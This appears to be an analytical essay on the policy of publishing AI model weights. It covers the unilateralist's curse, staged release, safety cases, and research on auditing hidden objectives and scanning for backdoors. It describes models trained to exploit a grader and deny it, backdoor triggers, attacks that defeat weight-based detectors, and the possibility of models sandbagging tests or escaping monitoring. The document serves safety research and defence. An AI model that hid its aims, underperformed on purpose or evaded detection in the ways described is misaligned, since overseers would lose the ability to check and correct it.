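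A developer can delay publishing a model's weights and still publish them later. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. The company cited the risk that people would use the model for attack as well as defence, and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations and preparations. Z.ai was evidently able to wait for a while in a competitive market. Waiting a full year would be much harder, because new open models appear every few months and a year-old model has lost many of its customers. Delay also hurts defenders, since a company in Hugging Face's position in July 2026 would have had to do without the weights.

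### Why one optimistic developer is enough

Withholding a dangerous model achieves little if another developer publishes an equally dangerous one a month later. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why someone is likely to publish even if everyone means well.

Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one publishes. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 64 per cent. In general, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each developer's chance of error and *N* is the number of developers.

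Ten developers is a realistic number, since DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta have all published weights. The group goes wrong even though nobody in the calculation is reckless or greedy, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone and is also the most likely to have made a mistake. Commercial pressure, which Bostrom and colleagues leave out, would presumably raise each developer's chance of error.

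One of their examples is the release of wild rabbits in nineteenth-century Australia. Many landowners could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland, and the restraint of all the other landowners did nothing to prevent it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several ways for people in this position to become less willing to act alone. Developers could pool their evidence before deciding. If they can't, each could ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic of the group. In the paper's example of four parties with equally unreliable estimates, each should act only if its estimate of the net benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Developers could also let the group decide, by a vote or through an institution.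 American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until participants at a conference at Asilomar in California had agreed on safety guidelines.

National laws only partly solve the problem, because release then depends on the most permissive country instead of the most optimistic developer. This is the strongest reason for Amodei's view that testing must include China. Seger and colleagues doubted that all developers would adopt risk assessments voluntarily, and wanted governments to enforce them through liability, licensing or fines. A developer's incentive to wait also depends on what other developers do. If it expects a rival to publish an equivalent model within months, *T* in the calculation above is barely longer than the trial, and waiting gains almost nothing.

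The figure of 40 per cent assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but in practice they read the same research and run many of the same tests. If they all made exactly the same mistake, the chance that anyone published would fall back to 5 per cent, but in that case all ten would publish. The figure for any real group must lie between the two. Shared tests can make it less likely that anyone publishes, but a flaw in them would mislead every developer at once.

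Another objection is that a rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good in the past, since dissidents and inventors often acted against the judgement of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the objection might be right, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness helped them. Neither answer settles the historical question, but a rule that applied only to releases that might kill thousands of people would affect almost no inventors or whistleblowers.

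The curse also applies to vetoes. If ten regulators each had a veto and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, they would block 40 per cent of safe models. A system of mandatory tests therefore needs some way to reach one decision, or it will allow too few releases.

Alexander doubts that anyone will build such a system in time, and thinks its advocates should not use their influence to try. He argues that governments much prefer reacting to disasters to preparing for them. He expects criminals to use open models to hack companies and cause billions of dollars in damage, after which governments will ban open weights if defenders have not found an answer. He expects the same of bioterrorism. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one, and he argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier.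 He thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough to alarm a government into acting.

A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. Alexander's plan therefore works only if danger grows gradually, so that the models already public when the ban begins are only moderately dangerous. The main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between slightly dangerous models and catastrophic ones. He thinks it likelier that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, and that hacking alone would provide the warning. That bet is reasonable for hacking but much less so for pandemics, because the first successful attack might itself be the catastrophe.

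### Whether open models make loss of control more likely

Alexander makes an exception for an AI that tries to take power from people, because a clever one would hide its intentions until it could succeed, so people would have no small disaster to learn from. Serious loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can't stop it.

Most research on preventing this assumes a fairly careful operator who limits what an AI agent can reach, has other software check the agent's actions, and keeps the means to shut it down. These precautions take money and effort. Once a model's weights are public, large numbers of people can run it, and some will take no precautions because they are in a hurry, don't know the risk or don't believe in it. A few may remove the safeguards to see what happens. If one failure could be catastrophic, the arithmetic of the unilateralist's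 curse applies again, with thousands of participants instead of ten.

Seger and colleagues list abilities that might make such a failure severe, though they call them more speculative than misuse. They include escaping monitoring, obtaining money and computing power without permission, and copying the model's own weights out of the developer's control. Copying the weights would be hard for a closed model on guarded servers, but an open model's weights are already available for download. An open model would still need somewhere to run, and one that needs dozens of specialised chips can't run on a stolen laptop.

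Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.ai, by contrast left loss of control out of their list of the risks that open release makes worse, because they see "no substantial evidence" that it belongs there. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, the best-known recent case of AI agents escaping their limits, the July attack on Hugging Face, began with closed models inside OpenAI.

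The lack of evidence counts for less than it would in a field with good records. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that developers can't observe how people use published weights, so an agent that misbehaved on a private server might never be recorded. Models capable enough to cause serious trouble this way are also very new, so we can infer little from the past about what careless operators will do with the next ones.

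The framework also sets "red lines", which are outcomes it classes as unacceptable, and some of them concern loss of control. It recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses one. A model found to be capable of escaping human control would therefore stay closed under this framework too. The remaining dispute is whether a less capable model needs an extra margin of safety because careless people will run it.

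Supporters of open models also question whether closed developers are more careful. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, argues that the first serious incident will very probably happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model or using it carelessly. He adds that a single insider could leak a closed model, which then could not be recalled either. He may well be right about where the first accident will happen, because laboratories encounter new abilities first. But a laboratory that finds the problem can usually still switch the model off, as OpenAI did with its prototype. If the weights were published, accidents could happen in many more places, and the developer could not switch off other people's copies.

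Scott Alexander makes a more hopeful argument in Astral Codex Ten. The best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, so if closed developers learn to control their models, they will have half a year to warn everyone and prepare before open models become as dangerous. Even afterwards, defenders would have the stronger systems. The argument depends heavily on closed developers learning that control, and Alexander thinks nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people give it. The lead in general ability is also now shorter than six months. In that time, closed developers would have to recognise the danger, disclose it against their own commercial interest, and persuade every open developer with a similar model to hold it back.

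## The case for releasing when the evidence suffices

A developer that withholds a model out of caution still has to decide what would justify releasing it. On the conditional view, evidence can justify publishing a capable model, but it must cover what other people could do with the weights over many years. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 are attempts to turn this view into a procedure.

### Three proposals for deciding when to publish

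*A Safe Path to Open Weights* was published in July 2026 by Thinking Machines, an American company that had recently released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company proposes to widen access to a model in steps, considering both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. Trusted defenders would get early access through a monitored service to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders could fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal activity. The public would get monitored access before the weights were released, which would show how people try to misuse the model. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it might never release the weights.

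Thinking Machines based its decision to publish Inkling less on these steps than on a comparison with other open models. It ran its own tests and gave early access to four outside organisations, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, and Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions did about as well as existing open models on its tests of dangerous abilities, so it concluded that publication would probably not add material risk. As the company describes it, this fine-tuning removed refusals but did not train the models to be better at biology or hacking, which a determined attacker might do.

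Thinking Machines admits it has left the hardest questions for a later document. It has not yet said what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether the world is ready.

Tse and colleagues ask more of the developer in their framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai. Before publishing a model, the developer would give auditors full access to it and attack it in the ways outsiders could, including through harmful fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights. The developer would then compare the results with what people can already do using other models and tools. It would repeat the relevant tests after any material change in the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

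The developer would then judge the model on four dimensions. "Deployment environment" covers where people will run the model and who oversees them. "Threat source" covers who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with resources like the developer's own. The developer can't consider these groups separately, because a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. "Enabling capability" is the most that anyone with the weights could get the model to do. "Societal resilience" is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm, which improves, for example, when companies that make DNA check their customers' orders. A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb.

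The result puts the model in one of three zones. The developer can release a green model in full if the risk stays broadly acceptable even in maliciously retrained versions. A yellow model gets staged or restricted access, and a red one stays closed while the developer re-evaluates it. Tse and colleagues set a lower risk threshold for open models than for closed ones, so an ability that a closed developer could manage might be too dangerous to publish.

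Tse and colleagues combine the four dimensions by "holistic judgment", without a scale or formula, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. They also leave unclear whose resilience counts. They refer to the receiving society at the time of release, but published weights reach every society at once and stay there. If one country screens DNA orders and another doesn't, an attacker can order from the second. A cautious developer would presumably have to plan for the weakest defences an attacker could choose, and for those defences getting worse.

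Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose that government AI safety institutes, rather than developers, set the thresholds. The institutes would also develop the tests, and would work on both with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Formal international standards could follow, but they take too long to wait for. Most models could still be open. A model above the thresholds that had a clear scientific use would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data, or into a "sandbox" where people can work with it but can't take the weights out. Some models might never be safe enough to publish, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

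This settles who decides, but not what the thresholds should be. The institutes also have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues describe Britain's as strongly committed to testing advanced models and Singapore's as more concerned with particular applications, but can only urge the institutes to cooperate. Verified downloads are risky too, because a single researcher could make the model public by leaking the file. A sandbox avoids this risk but gives researchers less freedom.

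All three proposals therefore depend on somebody judging that the evidence is good enough. Özcan and colleagues suggest setting out that judgement in a safety case so that others can check it.

### Which safety arguments survive publication

Much of the later work on safety cases for AI builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's method, a developer first describes the whole system and the setting in which people will use it. The developer then lists the outcomes it has to rule out, such as terrorists using the model to make a biological weapon. Next, it defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. Finally, it divides the system into parts and argues that no part, alone or combined with others, is likely to cause any of those outcomes.

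Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security service says it is safe (deference).

Control arguments fail for open weights. They claim that filters, monitoring or limits on a model's access prevent it from causing a catastrophe, but publishing the weights lets others run the model without those controls. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition for such arguments.

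In a trustworthiness argument, a developer claims that a model behaves well even though it could do serious harm. The developer may be able to show this for the model it trained, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to behave differently. The argument still has some value against accidents for users who run the original version, such as a bank or hospital, but none against people who want the model to do harm.

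Deference arguments rely on the judgment of an AI adviser that is at least as credible as human experts. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought existing systems fell far short of this standard. A future adviser might meet it, but for an open model it would need good grounds for judging that every version anyone might make is safe.

Inability arguments, which claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, can still hold after its weights are released, because they already assume a model without restrictions. Testers work out how people could cause a catastrophe with the model if it were unrestricted, for example if its weights were open. They devise safe stand-in tasks, such as answering questions about weapons development, that the model would have to manage before it could help with any of these plans. They then fine-tune the model to do the tasks and check that it still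 fails.

Even this argument is weaker once the weights are published, because people may later train the model further or build better software that lets it plan and use tools. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer can watch for such progress and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, or can show a margin of safety in advance. A model has a wide margin if it fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous tasks. A developer that publishes the weights can't withdraw the model, so it needs to show the margin before release.

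The margin will probably shrink. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong for weak models but expect these arguments to fail as AI improves, because a system that could do half of the world's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Developers of closed models can then turn to control arguments, but developers of open models would need something else.

Four claims could still support an open release:

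- The model can't do grave harm even after tampering.
- The model lacks dangerous knowledge, and restoring it is costly.
- Publication adds little to the risk from models and tools that people already have.
- Defences outside the model are good enough to stop the harm.

The claim about tampering is a full inability argument. Under the weaker claim about missing knowledge, someone could make the model dangerous, but doing so would take too much money, time or skill to be worthwhile. Developers can try to make it this difficult by filtering the training data, a technique that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found useful but "not unbreakable" for open models.

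The claim about added risk could be true even of a model that helps terrorists, as long as they could get the same help elsewhere. The claim about outside defences is a control argument that depends on companies that screen DNA orders, programmers who patch software, and many other people whom the developer doesn't employ and can't instruct.

### A claim tree for a fictional model

A claim tree lays out a safety case from the top claim down to the evidence. Suppose a company wants to publish Plover, a fictional model that writes good software. The company filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. Its top claim might be that, for as long as copies circulate, no version of Plover will cause an incident that would have been unlikely without the model and that kills at least 100 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

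The figures in that claim follow *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Its reviewers had to define severe harm themselves because Google DeepMind had not. A developer that leaves the term undefined can decide after an accident that the harm wasn't severe.

The claim is much harder to defend than its equivalent for a closed model because it must hold "for as long as copies circulate". Clymer and colleagues propose that a safety case cover a limited "deployment window", which the developer can extend only after a reassessment. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody defeats the case, for example by finding a cheap method of restoring Plover's missing biology. With annual reviews, the developer of a closed model runs about a 2 per cent risk before its next chance to act. Over ten years of circulation, the chance that somebody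 defeats the case for Plover is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent.

The yearly chance could fall if defences improve and attackers move on to better models, or rise as people learn to get more out of old weights. The company has to argue for one of these in advance, whereas a closed developer can wait and see.

The top claim needs a branch for each kind of severe harm, and all the branches must hold. The biology and cyberattack branches each have two supporting claims here, either of which would be enough to establish the branch.

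| Branch | Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Plover doesn't know how to help make a pandemic pathogen, and restoring the knowledge costs too much for likely attackers | Records of what the filter removed; attempts by outside biologists and programmers to put it back, with their costs | A cheap way of retraining the model, or a search tool that hands it the missing documents |
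| Biology | DNA suppliers would stop the orders that an attacker needs | Test orders placed with suppliers in many countries, repeated over time | One capable supplier that doesn't check, or an attack that needs no such order |
| Cyberattack | Plover can't carry out a major attack even after hostile training | Worst-case tests with the best available software around the model; failure at much easier attacks | Better software or training methods that let it succeed |
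| Cyberattack | Attackers can already download models that are just as useful | The same worst-case tests on rival open models, and a comparison of cost and ease of use | Plover proves much cheaper or easier to use, or the tests miss something it does better |
| Loss of control | Without safeguards, Plover can't keep itself running against its operator's wishes | Tests of whether it can obtain money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown | Several copies manage together what one can't, or the model fails the tests on purpose |

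Safety engineers call the facts in the last column defeaters. Some concern the quality of the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering. The company could therefore do everything in the table and still not know how close its testers had come to what a good attacker could achieve.

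Other defeaters show that the tests measured the wrong thing. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both an expert human's skill at acting unnoticed and some awareness of its own situation, and that it lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on the case for three months, pointed to the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The damage required access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, but no concealment. A model with similar access might therefore do severe harm without any skill at stealth, so a low score on stealth tests would be less reassuring than DeepMind supposed.

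Plover's company could make the same kind of mistake. If it tested whether the model could explain laboratory methods, but attackers mostly needed help organising the work, the company would learn little from a poor score.

### Why three arguments may be no better than one

The strength of a developer's case depends on how its arguments combine. Suppose there are three arguments, each 80 per cent likely to be sound, and their errors are independent. If any one of them is enough, the case fails only if all three fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If the case needs all three, the chance that it holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

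Plover's tree contains both combinations. If every row is independently 80 per cent likely to be sound, biology and cyberattack each have a 96 per cent chance of holding, because each has two supporting claims and either is enough. Loss of control has only one, so its chance is 80 per cent. The chance that the whole case holds is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.8, or 74 per cent. The other 26 per cent is the chance that the case fails to establish its claim, not the chance of a catastrophe, because a model may be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad.

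In practice the errors will rarely be independent, because several arguments tend to rely on the same capability tests. A developer uses these tests to show that the model is weak, to check whether its attempts to restore dangerous knowledge worked, and to compare the model with its rivals. Even the case for outside defences depends on an expected level of attack, which is based on the tests. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, all these arguments may fail together.

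Suppose half of each argument's 20 per cent chance of failure comes from the shared tests. There is then a 10 per cent chance that the tests are misleading and all three arguments fail. In the other 90 per cent of cases, each fails for its own reasons with a chance of one in nine, which keeps its total chance of failure at 20 per cent. The chance that all three fail is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1 per cent,

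which is more than twelve times the figure of 0.8 per cent. If every possible failure came from the tests, the chance would be 20 per cent and the second and third arguments would add nothing.

A case that needs all its arguments to hold is more likely to succeed when they share sources of error, because they then tend to fail together. In the example with half the risk shared, the chance that all three arguments hold rises from 51 to 63 per cent. But developers usually offer extra arguments as back-ups, and shared errors do the most damage to that kind of case.

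The decision on Inkling relied heavily on shared tests. Thinking Machines ran the same kinds of tests for dangerous abilities on its altered models as on the originals. It used the results to judge what the models could do and whether they added to existing risk. FAR.AI's testing provided a partly independent check.

A second kind of evidence would therefore often be more useful to a developer than another round of similar tests. For example, placing a test order with a DNA supplier shows whether the supplier checks its customers, and the result doesn't depend on how well anyone tested the model.

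The DeepMind reviewers also listed either/or reasoning among the case's departures from normal practice. Such reasoning can tempt a developer to leave two arguments half-finished and hope that one of them is right. The 80 per cent figure is only a guess unless each row in Plover's tree is strong enough on its own.

### The criticism from safety engineering

Some specialists in older safety-critical industries think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that engineers normally begin by identifying the hazards. They then change the design to remove those hazards or make them less likely, record what they did, and keep the case up to date until the system goes out of use. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly write about a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy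 because tests found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the case for its safety.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn that safety cases like this can become "paper safety", documents that confirm what an organisation already believes. The phrase comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. He found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. Someone writing a safety case for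 an open model could easily make a similar assumption, since no earlier open model has caused a catastrophe.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that developers should focus on gathering evidence about risk, because writing safety cases harms their thinking. If developers must defend the conclusion that a model is safe, they may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. They therefore consider his criticism fair when applied to the version of the method used in AI, but not to the method itself.

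The AI researchers they criticise don't seem to have published a direct reply, but their earlier work partly answers the criticism. Clymer and colleagues based their procedure on an established engineering technique for working out how systems fail, and they require developers to name the unacceptable outcomes near the start. They also wanted independent experts to write an opposing "risk case", so that evaluators would hear the best argument against deployment. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. An opposing case could still be useful for AI, because developers have strong commercial reasons to find their own models safe.

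Two other works come closer to answering the criticism in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how outside reviewers used a method from safety engineering to find serious gaps in that case, which suggests that the older tools can work on AI systems. But the reviewers did not have DeepMind's hazard analysis, if one existed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) divides arguments into inability, control and alignment, as the AI literature does, but notes that engineers would usually list the hazards first and build the case around them. Plover's tree does this, although its company would still need to show that it hadn't left out a branch.

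For open models, the criticism is strongest on timing. The developer controls the model only until publication, so the developer's most important safety decisions are what to leave out of the training data and how capable to make the model. If the developer starts the safety case after training, changing either decision may mean rebuilding much of the model.

The engineers' remedy also assumes more control than an open developer has. After an accident, an aircraft operator can revise its safety case and ground the fleet until it fixes the fault. An open model's developer can revise the safety case too, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Engineers also expect a named person or organisation to take responsibility for the remaining risk and to spend more on reducing it if necessary. Tse and colleagues leave open who that would be once someone else has altered the model.

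## What examining the weights can and cannot reveal

A safety case for an open-weight model would rest partly on evidence from examining the model. An examiner might want to find hidden behaviours, explain why the model acts as it does, or establish the limits of what anyone could make it do. Researchers have made real progress in finding hidden behaviours, though mostly ones they planted themselves in fairly small models. They can explain a little of what goes on inside a model, but they can't yet tell from its weights what it could never do, which is what a developer worried about severe misuse most needs to know.

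### Auditing games

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of scoring well with the automatic grader used in its training, even where the grader was wrong. They trained the model on invented documents describing the grader's supposed mistakes, such as rating any recipe higher if it included chocolate, and on answers that exploited some of those mistakes. They also trained it not to admit to the aim when asked.

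Four teams then investigated. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests, like a customer of a closed service. Only the first three found the hidden aim. They studied the model's internal activity, tried to expose the aim with trick prompts, and searched the training data.

No team had the weights without the training data, which is the access people get when they download a DeepSeek or Moonshot model. The result therefore shows that extensive access works better than very little, but not how much the weights contribute on their own.

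In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such exercises repeatable by using an AI investigator instead of human teams. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of passing off faked solutions to impossible programming problems as real. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models, and trained all of them not to confess. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

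| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The investigator asks questions as a user would | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many opening passages, and the suspect continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The suspect writes what it expects a user to say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The suspect has to continue answers whose first words somebody else chose | 51.6% |
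| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing tool | The investigator reads conversations that Petri has already held with the suspect | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software adds a pattern associated with honest answers to the suspect's internal activity | 22.3% |

Of these tools, only honesty steering needs access to the model's internal activity, and it did worst. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. Other white-box tools did better. The five white-box tools together raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models with the most effective training against confession.

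Weights are still useful to an auditor. The three best methods in the table require control over the raw text a model receives, which chat services usually don't offer but anyone with a private copy has. Examining internal activity also sometimes revealed what conversation missed. In one group of models, the investigator discovered a hidden hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, but in 14 of 16 with an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. However, prefilling with a helper did just as well, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts.

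The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, had an average success rate of 22 per cent on these models across the tools, even though it had been told there was something to find and had ten guesses. A stronger investigator would presumably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because behaviour planted by brief, narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually.

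### Scanning weights for backdoors

A backdoor is harder to find than most hidden behaviours because the model acts normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for triggers in open-weight models without prior information about the triggers or their effects. Their paper, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues), starts from the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them.

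The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write what follows under 510 settings. A backdoored model often reproduces the training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and places each one in front of ordinary requests. A real trigger tends to have three measurable effects. The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the request, and its output becomes much more predictable and differs greatly from what it would have written without the phrase.

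The scanner may need to recover only part of a trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts often set off the behaviour too. In the smallest model they tested for this, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in eighteen. The false-alarm rate matters for a site that wants to scan everything it hosts, because even a 1 per cent rate would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 clean models.

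Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 200 times larger than the largest of them. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. It has more trouble with, for example, a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because code can be insecure in many ways. Insecure code is presumably closer to what a serious attacker would want than a fixed insult, the response in one of the main test cases.

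A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 passages without a prompt, and only one was related to Harry Potter. They didn't run Microsoft's full procedure, but a scanner that depends on leaked text will work poorly on a model that rarely leaks any.

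One method trains a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on harmless text, then looks for inputs on which the two still differ. It made the one relevant passage stand out. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, an informal summary of the method, explains that the difference also appears on inputs close to the trigger, which makes the search easier. But the method requires a clean model to start from. Someone examining a company's altered version of a Llama model can use the original, but nobody outside DeepSeek has a clean counterpart of a DeepSeek model.

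In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether backdoors could be detected without a clean counterpart of the model or any training data. The examiner knew only what kind of bad behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Some responded to a single word, others responded to a style of writing, and some disparaged a famous person whenever the conversation was about that person. Three automated methods of searching for a trigger never found one. The methods instead found strings of text that broke the model's safeguards in general, which is a different fault from a backdoor.

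A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor itself worked. The researchers tried about 24,000 word fragments one at a time on some 150 requests and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. But they had put the trigger on the list, and a real examiner can't count on that. A complete list of two-fragment triggers would have 576 million entries. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They did find that poisoned models were often unusually easy to manipulate in other ways, so an examiner might become suspicious of a model without finding the trigger.

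All these methods run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) instead tries to read the trigger from the weights alone. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each text fragment in the vocabulary. It then compares the result with those from a few versions altered without a backdoor, because any further training of the same model tends to amplify the same fragments. On two small models, the top-ranked fragment out of about 50,000 belonged to the real trigger in all 14 cases.

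Khilar then tested attacks on the method. An attacker who knew how it worked could train the model to keep the telltale measurement low. The method then failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Khilar, an independent researcher working alone, tested only small models, and quotes a warning from TrojAI, an American government research programme on backdoors, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". In earlier work that Khilar cites, a detector separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

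Inspection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some simple kinds of network a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with the full weights and training data.

Some backdoors in language models may still be detectable. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if an attacker can only slip wrongly labelled examples into the training data, and those examples are enough to teach the model when to misbehave, then the same number of labelled examples would let a defender learn the rule too. But the defender has to obtain those examples, and someone who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has none. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting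 that there is one. The result also doesn't protect against a dishonest developer, who controls all of training and can write a backdoor into the weights directly.

### How far anyone can explain a model

An examiner could learn more from an explanation of a model's behaviour than from a list of observed behaviours. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen, the examiner needs to know whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, because further training can easily undo a refusal. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by recording the numbers a model computes as it runs.

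Those numbers are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. A common method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Researchers label each feature, for example "AI regulation" or "French text", after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They then strengthen or suppress the feature to see whether the output changes, because a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it.

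An examiner can find reliable evidence of a fault in one part of a model and still not know where to repair it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows this in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which researchers at Inria in Paris had trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers found features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but changing such features did not necessarily affect the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. Khilar had a similar problem when he found a trigger in particular weights and restored all of them to their original values. The backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

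Some of the most detailed explanations of how a model works come from a laboratory that does not release its models' weights. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

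This was good evidence about single answers, but a safety case needs much broader evidence. Understanding how a model finds the capital of Texas doesn't show how it would respond to a question nobody has asked it.

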